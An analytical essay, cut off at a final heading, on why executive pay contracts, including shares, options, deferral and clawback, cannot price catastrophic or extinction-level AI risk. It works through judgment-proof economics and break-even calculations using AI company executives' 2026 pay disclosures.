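# Why executive pay cannot price catastrophic or extinction-level AI outcomes

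## How AI chief executives are paid and how pay can be tied to risk

A company's board pays its executives a salary and often a bonus, but in technology firms most of the pay is shares or promises of shares. Boards use pay to hire and keep executives, and also to steer them, on the theory that executives who gain when the company gains will make decisions the owners like. But a decision that raises profit can also put outsiders at risk, so some boards write contracts that delay pay, or that let the board cancel it after a failure or take it back. Bank regulators have required some of these terms since the 2008 financial crisis.

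The companies that build the most capable AI systems raise the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned prospective investors in a draft prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to a Reuters report quoted in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Could a pay contract lead someone in his position to weigh such an outcome as society would?

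### Pricing a risk

Pricing a risk means making the person who decides bear a cost equal to the harm expected from the decision. Take a chemical plant whose manager can save $2 million by putting off the replacement of a worn relief valve for a year. Suppose that the delay adds one chance in a hundred of an explosion, and that an explosion would do $300 million of damage to the neighbours. The expected harm is the probability times the damage:

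0.01 × $300 million = $3 million

That exceeds the saving, so society would want a new valve. If the neighbours can sue and the company can pay, the company will want one too, out of self-interest. If it has an insurer that understands valves, the insurer will raise the premium by about $3 million.

The company bears this cost, though, while the manager makes the decision. A pay contract can align his incentives with the company's without making him bear the whole $300 million. Suppose he receives 1% of what the plant saves, which is $20,000, and forfeits 1% of any damage, which gives him a 1-in-100 chance of losing $3 million. His expected loss is $30,000, more than the $20,000 he would gain, so he replaces the valve. Any percentage leads him to the right choice, provided that it is the same for savings and damage and he has enough money to cover the loss.

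The Common Dreams essay starts from the same kind of accident, an explosion at a chemical plant. It argues that victims can draw on liability insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds, all of which depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards. The essay advocates licensing AI models before release, but a reader can accept its account of the plant without supporting that proposal.

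### Three sizes of harm

What pay can do depends on how large the harm is. The smallest harms are those the company can pay for, like the explosion, and a rich company can pay for a wide range of them. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* put its expected proceeds from selling shares that November at a further $79.4 billion. Victims could not count on all of this money, because the company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly $70 billion of that within a year.

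Even so, the range includes some harms that lawmakers would treat as grave. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. That dollar threshold is less than 1% of Anthropic's cash.

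From here on, "catastrophe" means harm greater than the company and its executives could ever pay for, in a world where courts still work. Victims can sue and win, and prosecutors can bring charges, but most of the damage goes uncompensated. The threshold depends on the company. A loss that would bankrupt a start-up may only reduce a large company's profits for a quarter, but no company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic.

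An extinction-level outcome is human extinction, or a collapse so complete that nobody is left to sue, pay or punish. It needs a separate name because some penalties, such as prison, are still possible after a catastrophe but not after an extinction-level outcome. Economists would call both tail risks, meaning outcomes with a low probability and a very large loss, although Amodei's figure of 25 percent, taken at face value, is not a low probability.

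### One bonus, paid in different ways

Suppose the board of an AI company awards its chief executive a $1 million bonus for 2026, while the company's shares trade at $100. The simplest way to pay her is in cash in January, and she keeps the money however her decisions turn out.

The board could instead give her 10,000 shares, so that she gains and loses along with the other owners. Or it could give her stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed today, called the exercise price. If the board values each option at $25, the same $1 million buys 40,000 of them, and she will use them only if the share price rises above $100. A fourth possibility is debt-like pay, a fixed sum that the company owes her later, which she loses if the company fails and which does not grow if it thrives. A company pension is the usual example.

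| Form of the $1 million bonus | Shares rise to $200 | Shares fall to $50 | Company fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, paid at once | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10,000 shares | $2 million | $0.5 million | nothing |
| 40,000 options at $100 | $4 million | nothing | nothing |
| Debt-like pay of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |

Stock options encourage a chief executive to gamble once the share price has fallen well below the exercise price. Her options then have no value left to lose, so she gains if a reckless plan revives the shares and is no worse off if it sinks the company. Debt-like pay, such as a pension owed by the company, discourages such gambles because she gains nothing extra if they succeed and loses the pension if the company fails. This gives her a reason to protect the company's survival, but not to prevent harm to outsiders that leaves the company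 solvent, since her pension would be unaffected.

Technology companies mostly use restricted stock units (RSUs). An RSU is a promise to give an executive a share once she meets stated conditions. The unit then vests, meaning the share is hers. If 10,000 units vest in equal yearly parts over four years and she leaves after two, she forfeits 5,000.

The remaining terms concern pay she has already earned. Deferral means holding it back for a fixed number of years, so the company might keep her million until 2032. Malus means cancelling deferred pay before the company hands it over. If the board learns in 2030 that she overrode a failed safety test in 2026, it can cancel the payment. Clawback means recovering pay she has already received. If the board learns of the test only in 2034, it has to demand the million back and perhaps sue for it, and by then she may have spent it. Malus and clawback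 each need a trigger, an event named in the contract that entitles the board to act, and their effect depends heavily on which event the board chose.

### What AI chief executives earn and own

Anthropic disclosed its executives' pay on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public. *Executive Compensation*, a drafting guide from the law firm Cooley, explains that the rules for such filings cover salary, equity awards, deferred compensation and severance.

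Amodei's pay package for 2025 was $17.96 million. Financial Express (2026) broke it down into $654,167 of salary, $9.26 million of RSUs, $4.03 million of options and $4.01 million of other items, the largest of which was $2.75 million for his personal security. The 992,500 options had an exercise price of $2.38 and vested monthly through 2025. The 1,717,000 RSUs depended on both his continued service and the registration statement for the share sale taking effect. A twelfth was due to meet the service condition on 20 February 2026 and the rest in quarterly instalments, which at an even pace would take until late 2028. Most Anthropic employees have similar terms with a longer, four-year service period, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

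The second condition is no longer an obstacle. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83, and the first trade was at $111.50. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price, the RSUs recorded in the 2025 accounts at $9.26 million were worth about $143 million.

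Amodei's stake as a founder is worth far more than even that. According to the shareholder table in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, he held 240,637,980 shares before the listing, including some options and RSUs, and planned to sell 3,378,378 of them in the offering. At $83 a share, the sale would bring him about $280 million before fees, and his remaining 237 million shares would be worth roughly $19.7 billion, more than a thousand times his 2025 package. That value is before the charitable pledge he and his co-founders have made. The Tech Portal reported that the co-founders cannot sell more shares for up to 365 days.

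A stake of that size already puts some price on harm. It is between 1.3% and 1.8% of the company, depending on whether one counts the shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. If Anthropic had to pay $1 billion in damages and its value fell by as much, Amodei would lose roughly $13 million to $18 million. He would bear about the same share of the harm as of the gains, a match that the plant manager's contract had to create artificially. So for harm that the company can pay for, a founder's shares do much to tie his wealth to risk without any special clause.

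Elon Musk's pay at SpaceX, which Mint (2026) counts among the AI-focused technology firms, is weighted much more towards the upside. His salary in 2025 was $54,080. The board has granted him one billion restricted shares, in addition to the roughly 5 billion he already had. Fortune (2026) reported two conditions for the award, neither of which concerns harm to anyone: a market value of $7.5 trillion, and a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. According to another Fortune (2026) report, the award comes in 15 slices of about 67 million shares, each with its own target for market value. The top target is more than four times the $1.75 trillion at which SpaceX expected to list. If the company falls short, Musk keeps the shares he already had and misses out on the extra ones, so the award resembles an option with a very high exercise price.

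Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is unusual in holding no direct equity in his company. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports an interview in which he said he has only "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor. He now calls not taking equity a mistake, and he later repeated the regret at The New York Times's DealBook Summit. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* gave his salary as around $76,000 a year and put the stake of his co-founder Greg Brockman at nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. Altman is wealthy from other investments, but OpenAI's board could defer or cancel little beyond his salary.

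Annual pay figures are a poor guide in general. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent, made $10.9 million in 2025 on the ordinary measure, most of it for his security. Mint reported a figure of $213.9 million on another official measure, which includes changes in the value of unvested shares. Courtney Yu of the pay-data firm Equilar told Reuters that founders can typically live off the equity they already own and take little annual pay.

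### Whether any of this pay depends on safety

The press accounts of Anthropic's filing mention no pay term that refers to safety. The vesting conditions they describe are continued service and the company's stock market listing. Financial Express described the trigger for the company's clawback policy as a financial restatement, a correction of accounts already published. The policy would therefore not apply if a model injured thousands of people while the accounts were accurate. The company also forbids executives to hedge their shares by buying protection against a fall in the price, so they bear the loss if the price falls. Newspaper summaries can omit details, so this is better evidence about the large equity awards, whose conditions several outlets describe in the same way, than about how the board sets a salary.

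Executive pay is also absent from the legislative proposals of autumn 2026, as the press has reported them. Amodei published an outline for a law on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its measures: risk assessments before training, independent testing with a government power to block, evaluators inside the companies, safety thresholds, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor. Anthropic's draft bill covers testing, disclosure and blocking. Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care and government auditors, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The Common Dreams essay asks for licensing, evaluation, liability and financial backstops. None of these accounts names anyone who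 wants to defer or recover an AI executive's pay on safety grounds. Four proposals are a small sample, and a scholar or an investor may have made the case elsewhere, but lawmakers do not seem to be debating it.

A board could act without a law. It could add a third condition to the next RSU grant, for example that outside evaluators find no serious breach of the company's safety rules during the vesting period, or it could extend the clawback to executives who conceal a dangerous test result. At Anthropic, this would be up to the compensation committee, chaired by Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, chose four of the seven directors, so people without shares could at least press for such a term. In *Anthropic Files Its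 S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of the trust. He judged it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and noted that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Even a board willing to tie Amodei's pay to safety could put only a small part of his wealth at risk. His RSU grants from 2025 and 2026 total about 4.6 million units, worth about $384 million at the offer price. A safety condition on all of them would put at risk the equivalent of 2% of his holding. Nearly all the rest is shares he already owns, which a condition on future vesting cannot affect.

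## The case that no executive can lose enough money

A founder's existing shares tie her wealth to the harm her company causes only while the company can pay for it. Once the damages exceed what the company is worth, her shares are worth nothing, and she loses no more if the harm gets worse. Economists worked out the consequences of this limit for ordinary accidents decades before anyone applied it to AI.

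### Harm beyond a person's wealth

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell analysed people and firms that are "judgment-proof", meaning they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. His example is a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. A court can order him to pay the whole sum but can take only what he has, so the other $70,000 of harm gives him no further reason to avoid the accident.

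The same thing can happen at the chemical plant, where putting off a new valve saves $2 million and adds one chance in a hundred of a $300 million explosion. Suppose that the company that owns the plant is worth only $50 million. Its expected loss from the delay is then:

0.01 × $50 million = $0.5 million

That is less than the saving, so the company keeps the old valve, although the expected harm is still $3 million. It would buy the new one only if it had more than $200 million to lose. It would also keep the old valve if the explosion could do $300 billion of damage.

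Shavell stated the general case in a few symbols. Let x be the cost of the care that a company takes, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and ℓ the loss if an accident happens. Society does best when the company picks the x that minimises

x + p(x)ℓ

A company with assets y, smaller than ℓ, and no particular aversion to risk picks the x that minimises

x + p(x)y

Since y is smaller than ℓ, each bit of extra care is worth less to the company than to society, and the company takes too little. Shavell proved that care rises with assets, and that a company with few enough assets takes none. The cap also distorts the decision whether to take on a dangerous activity. If the activity brings the company a benefit b, it is socially worthwhile only when b exceeds x + p(x)ℓ, but the company goes ahead whenever b exceeds x + p(x)y. A power company with assets of $100 million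 might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. For an AI company, the equivalent decision is whether to train or release a model at all, which may matter more than the precautions it takes along the way.

The cap does less damage when companies are liable only for carelessness. Under strict liability a company pays for every accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a $2 million valve would cut the chance of an explosion from 3% to 2% at a company worth $150 million. Under strict liability the valve saves the company an expected 1% of $150 million, or $1.5 million, so it doesn't buy the valve. Under a negligence rule, buying the valve frees the company from liability altogether, which saves it an expected 3% of $150 million, or $4.5 million, so it buys the valve. Shavell showed that companies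 under a negligence rule start taking proper care at asset levels below the harm they might cause.

A board could copy this by making an executive forfeit shares for skipping a required safety test, but it would have difficulty knowing what to require. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Your AI Breaks It?* that AI safety is still an unsolved technical problem, so a developer can follow every known best practice and still release a dangerous model. He therefore preferred strict liability, but recognized that Shavell's cap applies to it. Damages for an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer, and the company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

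### The least a manager must stand to lose

Unlike Shavell's injurer, who decides for himself and pays with his own money, an executive works under a contract, and her employer can promise her future pay and then withhold it. In *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (2010), Biais, Mariotti and colleagues worked out the best such contract for a manager who can make rare, large losses less likely but whose efforts nobody else can observe. They had in mind disasters such as the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas refinery and the bank losses of 2007 and 2008, where the damage to society far exceeded anything the banks could have withheld from their executives.

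The manager in their model has no money of her own, so the only way to punish her is to cut the pay she expects in future. Accidents strike at random. Carelessness raises their yearly probability by an amount written Δλ, and it brings her a private benefit, such as effort saved, of B a year for each unit of the firm's size X. Let H be the amount of future pay that she loses when an accident happens. She prefers to be careful if the expected cost of carelessness is at least as large as the benefit:

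Δλ × H ≥ X × B

H ≥ X × B / Δλ

Suppose neglecting safety is worth $1 million a year to an executive and adds five percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident. An accident would have to cost her at least $20 million ($1 million / 0.05) to deter her.

The damage from the accident does not appear in this condition, so losing $20 million deters the manager equally well whether the accident costs $300 million or $300 billion. This makes it easier to control risk through pay, because the contract can outweigh her temptation without making her bear the harm.

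The size of the harm matters indirectly, though. If carelessness adds only one chance in 10,000 a year of an accident, the manager has to stand to lose $1 million / 0.0001, or $10 billion, to make taking care worthwhile for her. Society would want her to prevent so small a risk only if the accident would cost more than $10 billion. So the larger the possible harm, the smaller the risks that society wants her to prevent, and the more she has to stand to lose before she will prevent them.

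Biais and colleagues also proposed shrinking the project when a manager has too little at stake. Say the manager is due $30 million in future pay and an accident costs her $20 million of it. The remaining $10 million is too little to keep her careful, so the owners halve the firm, which halves both her temptation to be careless and the loss needed to offset it. Under the best contract, she is paid only after a long enough stretch without accidents, and the firm expands only once she has enough to lose. Biais and colleagues suggested that regulators likewise tie a bank's size to its capital and cut managers' pay after large losses. The cut should be deeper where carelessness is more tempting or harder to detect.

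Much of this scheme depends on the firm surviving its accidents. The owners shrink the firm after one accident to prevent the next, which they cannot do if a catastrophe has destroyed it. Rewards for a clean record also do little to encourage care when an accident is very unlikely, because a careless manager will almost always collect the same reward as a careful one. The principle that nobody should run a project too large for what she has to lose still applies, provided that somebody enforces it before the accident.

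### An executive with $24 billion

In an illustrative example, the chief executive of an AI company holds $24 billion in its shares, or 1.6% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Some real stakes are about this large. Before Anthropic's listing, Mint put the stake of Tom Brown, the co-founder with the most shares, at nearly $24 billion on the valuation then expected. The chief executive in the example can release a new model now or wait for more safety testing. Releasing it now would add 10% to the company's value, but it carries a probability p of a catastrophe that makes her shares worthless. Waiting carries no such risk.

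The break-even probability is the chance of disaster at which she is indifferent between going ahead and holding back. She stands to gain $2.4 billion or lose $24 billion, so she is indifferent when

(1 − p) × $2.4 billion = p × $24 billion

p = 2.4 / 26.4 = 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 9%

If she thinks the risk is below 9%, she expects to profit from releasing early. The size of her holding doesn't change that threshold. With $24 million in shares, she would gain $2.4 million or lose $24 million, and the threshold would still be 9%. Granting her more shares, the usual way boards try to make executives careful, would therefore not make her more cautious about the release. Nor does the promise of Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their shares make them more cautious, because it reduces their gains and losses by the same proportion.

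Society has a different break-even point. Suppose that the early release is worth $10 billion to society as a whole. This is much less than the $150 billion increase in the company's value, on the assumption that the company takes most of that increase from its competitors. Suppose also that the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, which is the cost of 500,000 deaths if each counts as $10 million. Then

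(1 − p) × $10 billion = p × $5,000 billion

p = 10 / 5,010 ≈ 0.2%

If the risk is between 0.2% and 9%, she profits on average from a release that society should refuse. At 5%, her expected gain is about $1.1 billion and society's expected loss is about $240 billion. The plant manager chose correctly because his share of the damage equaled his share of the savings. This executive's gain equals 24% of society's gain, but her loss is less than 0.5% of society's loss.

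The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. If the whole $150 billion were a gain to society, society's break-even probability would rise to 2.9%, about a third of the executive's 9%. If the catastrophe cost $50 trillion, society's figure would fall to 0.02%, while hers would stay the same.

A founder who believed Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly might still have no financial reason to hold back, even though 25 percent is well above 9 percent. The estimate is for AI as a whole, but the founder's calculation should include only the risk added when one company releases one model now instead of later. That added risk could be far smaller, especially if competitors are about to release something similar.

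The company's other shareholders together stand to gain $150 billion or lose $1.5 trillion, so, like the executive, they break even at a 9% chance of the loss. Her pay works as intended in that it leads her to take the risks the owners would take. But the owners are themselves judgment-proof, since the law does not let victims pursue them for more than their shares. A board that considers only the owners' financial interests has no reason to make her more cautious than they are.

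#### Adding debt-like pay

Debt-like pay looks more promising, because it adds only to what she can lose. If the company owes her a sum D, her break-even condition becomes

(1 − p) × $2.4 billion = p × ($24 billion + D)

With D equal to $24 billion, her break-even probability falls from 9% to 4.8%. To bring it down to society's figure, her possible loss has to be 500 times her possible gain, since society stands to lose $5,000 billion for the sake of $10 billion:

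$24 billion + D = 500 × $2.4 billion = $1,200 billion

D = $1,176 billion

The company would have to owe one executive almost $1.2 trillion, nearly four-fifths of its market value. If it had seven founders with similar holdings, as Anthropic does, it would owe them more than five times what it is worth. A regulator could instead require executives to put up the money themselves, but hardly anyone could. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such rules can shut out people who lack the assets.

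Reducing her gain would be far cheaper. With $24 billion at risk, she would share society's break-even point if an early release brought her no more than $48 million, which is 0.2% of her holding instead of 10%. A board could achieve this by exchanging nearly all her shares for a fixed debt of the same value. A contract could therefore in principle match her incentives to society's in this example, but such a contract is unlikely. She owns her shares outright and would have to agree to the exchange, and the other shareholders would have to want a chief executive much more cautious than themselves. The contract would also leave her with the nonfinancial rewards of being first, such as fame and influence. If the catastrophe could cost $50 trillion, her gain would have to be no more than $4.8 million, and those other rewards could easily outweigh it.

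### Fear of ruin

All these calculations treat a dollar lost as equal to a dollar gained, which is unrealistic. An executive would mind falling from $24 billion to almost nothing far more than they would enjoy gaining another $2.4 billion. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns a level of satisfaction to each level of wealth. A common choice is the logarithm, where every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction.

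Suppose that the executive has logarithmic utility and would have $10 million left after the catastrophe. With wealth measured in millions of dollars, she breaks even when

(1 − p) × ln(26,400) + p × ln(10) = ln(24,000)

p = ln(26,400 / 24,000) / ln(26,400 / 10)

p = 0.0953 / 7.88 ≈ 1.2%

Fear of ruin cuts her break-even figure from 9% to 1.2%, so the objection has a good deal of force, but 1.2% is still six times society's figure. Leaving her poorer after the catastrophe does not close the gap. She would break even at 0.9% if she had $1 million left, and at 0.4% if she had a single dollar left.

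Suppose an executive is more risk-averse, and her satisfaction falls in proportion to one divided by her wealth, which economists count as twice the risk aversion of the logarithm. Her break-even probability is then about 0.004%, which makes her some fifty times more cautious than society. But she would also turn down a 10% gain over a 1-in-25,000 chance of ruin, and it is hard to imagine someone like that founding a start-up or keeping nearly all her wealth in one company. Amodei planned to sell only 1.4% of his shares in Anthropic's offering, which does not suggest that he is terrified of losing the rest. This is weak evidence, since he may have wanted to keep his influence or to avoid alarming investors.

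Even great fear would not solve the problem in general, because it responds to her own loss and not to other people's. The very fearful executive stops at 0.004% whatever the size of the harm. If the catastrophe cost a thousand times as much, $5 quadrillion, society's figure would be 0.0002%, and she would be about twenty times too bold. For a much smaller harm she would be too timid, and would refuse releases that were worth making. Her caution could match society's only by coincidence. (A catastrophe that might kill her too gives her another reason for caution, but her pay has nothing to do with it.)

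### Companies rich enough to pay

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout doubted that being judgment-proof is the main problem with AI companies' incentives. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, accepted that the effect is real and noted strong evidence for it in studies of environmental damage. He asked whether AI developers could pay damages of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and clearly could. Small developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic lacked the cash but might have raised it from investors. Trout wrote that his conclusion surprised him, because his earlier work had treated the judgment-proof problem as the main one.

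His figures for Anthropic are out of date, and newer ones strengthen his case. He valued the company at about $60 billion, and it now holds more than twice that in cash and short-term investments. But $20 billion is small next to the harms that worry people most. The table shows what the executive with 1.6% of a $1.5 trillion company would lose at different levels of harm, assuming damages reduce the company's value dollar for dollar until it reaches zero.

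| Harm | Her loss | Her loss as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.32 billion | 1.6% |
| $500 billion | $8 billion | 1.6% |
| $1.5 trillion | $24 billion | 1.6% |
| $5 trillion | $24 billion | 0.48% |
| $50 trillion | $24 billion | 0.05% |

Trout is right about the largest developers when harms are in the tens of billions of dollars. They can pay, and an executive with a large holding bears her share of the cost. The case is less certain for larger harms, up to the company's market value, because a company cannot spend its market value. That value depends on the profits investors expect, which a disaster could destroy. Victims might then go unpaid even if the damages were smaller than the company's value the day before. But the executive might lose everything, which would give her more reason for caution than the table implies.

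Trout's test does not apply to losses greater than the company's value, and he did not claim that it did. He called existential risks commercially uninsurable, but he expected work to prevent lesser catastrophes to reduce existential risks too, to the extent that the two are correlated.

Trout's other objection is that the judgment-proof model counts only the money a company or person has today, and leaves out future profits and everything people care about besides money. A calculation based on shares partly answers this, since a share price includes the profits that investors expect. Trout also asked readers whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. His gut feeling was that they would not. This is only an intuition, and it concerns the companies' money, of which Altman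 owns almost none. But if it is correct, it suggests that neither man would respond much to financial penalties of any kind, including lost pay.

Trout gave more weight to the race for market share, to underinvestment in safety research that competitors can copy, and to the overconfidence of founders. The race makes the pay problem worse because it increases what an executive gains by releasing early. If an early release added 30% to the value of her shares instead of 10%, her break-even probability would rise from 9% to 23%. If waiting let a competitor release first and halved her $24 billion, she would be choosing between a certain $12 billion and a gamble on keeping $24 billion, so on money alone she would release the model at any risk of catastrophe below 50%.

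## Why deferral ends too early and clawbacks cannot be collected

The break-even calculations assumed that the executive still holds her shares when the catastrophe happens. But a dangerous decision can take years to cause harm, and by then she may have left the company, sold her shares and spent the money. Deferral and clawback are the usual remedies.

### How long companies have to wait

Until October 2025, a highly paid senior banker in Britain could wait eight years for a full bonus. Payment could be deferred for up to seven years, and the banker then had to wait another 6 to 12 months to sell any shares included in the bonus, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, then cut the wait to four years and let payments begin after the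 first year instead of the third.

The effect is larger than the headline figures suggest. Under the PRA's *Remuneration* rules, a bank has to defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a large bonus and 60% of the rest. For a bonus of £1 million, that comes to

0.4 × £660,000 + 0.6 × £340,000 = £468,000

The bank may release a quarter of this sum, £117,000, at the end of each of the four years. Under the old rules it would have held back £600,000 and released it between the third and seventh years. If a problem emerges three and a half years after the award, the bank can now cancel at most £117,000 of that bonus, compared with £480,000 before.

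The regulators gave competitiveness as one of their reasons, since most other countries had shorter periods. The European Union's minimum is four to five years, according to the consultancy Mercer, with exemptions for smaller banks and for staff with small bonuses. If only one country imposed long deferral on its AI companies, it would probably come under similar pressure.

American law does not require companies in general to defer pay, but it does require listed companies to have a clawback policy. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, set the terms in Rule 10D-1. According to the SEC staff guide *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, the policy must cover the three completed financial years before the company has to correct its accounts. If a company finds in June 2030 that it must restate its profits, it has to recover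 any excess bonuses that executives received in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The rule applies to listed companies in almost any industry, while the European and British deferral rules apply only to financial firms.

### Rare accidents and late ones

Managers hold their positions for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter, so companies find it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. John Downer made this point about catastrophic technologies in *Rational Accidents* (2024), in a passage that Trout quotes. If a plant has one serious accident a century on average, a manager who runs it for five years has about a 5% chance of seeing one, so most careless managers will leave with a clean record and a full bonus.

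A manager whose carelessness causes a rare accident while she is in charge can still lose her job and her bonus, and a large enough penalty can make up for the low probability. She escapes the penalty when the harm comes after she has left, for example when she skips maintenance and the pipe bursts under her successor. Deferring pay is meant to address this delay, but it does nothing about rarity.

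Downer's point also applies less to founders than to hired managers. A founder who has run a company since it began and keeps nearly all his shares can expect to still be there for many of the consequences.

A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that a decision is certain to cause harm eventually, after m years on average, and that the harm is equally likely to appear in any month in which it has not appeared already. The chance that it appears within T years is then

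1 − e^(−T/m)

The chance that harm appears within a five-year deferral period is 81% if harm takes 3 years on average and 22% if it takes 20. The table gives the same calculation for other periods.

| Period | Average delay of 3 years | Average delay of 10 years | Average delay of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (SEC look-back) | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| 4 years (UK minimum deferral) | 74% | 33% | 18% |
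| 5 years (top of the EU minimum) | 81% | 39% | 22% |
| 7 years (UK clawback) | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years (UK clawback, extended) | 96% | 63% | 39% |

These figures make deferral look more effective than it is, because companies release the money in instalments. For a harm with a three-year delay, an average of only about £250,000 of the £1 million British bonus would be left to cancel. With a 20-year delay, the average is about £54,000.

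A board could try to make up for late harm with a larger penalty. If only 22% of harms appear in time, the penalty has to be about four and a half times as large to deter equally well. If a $20 million loss would otherwise be enough to deter an executive from neglecting safety, the penalty would have to be about $90 million.

The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) reported an internal analysis of how long banks took to discover the bad results of decisions. About 70% were discovered within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. The model, which assumes a constant chance of discovery, cannot fit both figures. If 70% are discovered within four years, the model implies an average delay of about 3.3 years, and 59% should be discovered within three. So the chance of discovery seems to rise for the first few years, and a short deferral period misses more bad results than the model predicts.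 The true delays may also be longer than the PRA's figures, since an analysis of discovered problems leaves out the slow ones that banks have yet to find.

#### What short AI timelines change

The delay between a decision about AI and the harm it causes depends on the decision and on how soon AI becomes capable of catastrophe. If a company releases a model that can help make a pathogen, someone might use it for that within months. If the company cuts the research it would need to control a much more capable system, the harm cannot happen until someone builds that system. Someone who expects the system in three years should expect a five-year deferral period to catch most of the harm, while someone who expects it in 20 years should expect the period to miss most of it. A person who gives equal odds to average delays of three and 20 years should expect a five-year period to catch about half.

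So the objection that deferral ends too early is weakest for people who think dangerous AI is close. Some harms would still come after deferral ends, because a company cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) once it has published them, and a thief could keep a stolen copy for years. But for people with short timelines, the main weakness of deferral is what happens to the withheld pay when the catastrophe comes.

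### The price of waiting longer

Deferring pay for longer, perhaps for 20 years, can fail as a remedy for slow harms because managers would rather have the money now. *Only Time Will Tell* (2021), by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, treats the length of deferral as a trade-off. Waiting reveals more about whether a manager took care, but the company has to promise her more money to make up for the delay.

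The executive who has to stand to lose $20 million from an accident can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that accidents take three years on average to appear, and that the board pays her a bonus after T years if none has appeared. Suppose also that she discounts future pay at 10% a year, so that a dollar due in T years is worth e^(−0.1T) to her today. The bonus then has to be at least

$20 million / [(1 − e^(−T/3)) × e^(−0.1T)]

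| Wait before payment | Accidents that have appeared by then | Value to her today of each dollar | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28% | $0.90 | $78 million |
| 4 years | 74% | $0.67 | $41 million |
| 10 years | 96% | $0.37 | $56 million |
| 20 years | 99.9% | $0.14 | $148 million |

If the board waits only one year to pay the bonus, it knows too little, and if it waits 20 years, the executive hardly cares about the money. A wait of a little over four years costs the board least. If accidents took 20 years on average to appear, the cheapest wait would be about eight years, the bonus would have to be $135 million, and two-thirds of the accidents would still come after the board had paid her. Even a board that chose the deferral period purely to encourage care would therefore pay the bonus before most slow harms appeared.

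A regulator might want a longer deferral than the owners do, because the owners ignore harm to outsiders. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) examines what happens when the law imposes a longer deferral. The rule controls when the company pays, but the company still decides how much care to pay for. In the example, a 20-year rule would raise the price of the same care from $41 million to $148 million. Owners who valued the executive's care at $100 million would pay for it without the rule but not with it. Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden (2019), in a commentary of the same title, compared such regulation to a tax on the gains from the contract.

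Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that strict deferral requirements "unambiguously backfire". Moderate ones reliably make a manager more careful only if she could earn enough elsewhere. If she has such offers, the company must match them under any rule, so the rule mainly delays pay the company would owe her anyway, which lets the company make that pay depend on results. If she has no such offers, the effect depends on how quickly information about her conduct arrives. In an earlier version of the paper, they also identified cases where regulators should not require deferral, and others where a clawback requirement adds something that deferral cannot.

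A leading AI executive could presumably earn a great deal elsewhere, so a moderate rule deferring her annual pay for four or five years might work relatively well. But the model assumes that the company's pay is what keeps her there. A founder with $20 billion in shares could turn down a deferred bonus with little effect on her wealth.

British banks provide some evidence that companies respond to deferral rules by raising fixed pay, which they cannot cancel after a failure. The Bank of England expected the shorter deferral periods to help reverse the banks' trend towards higher fixed pay. The deferral rules may be only part of the cause, since Britain also capped bankers' bonuses until 2023.

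### From trigger to payment

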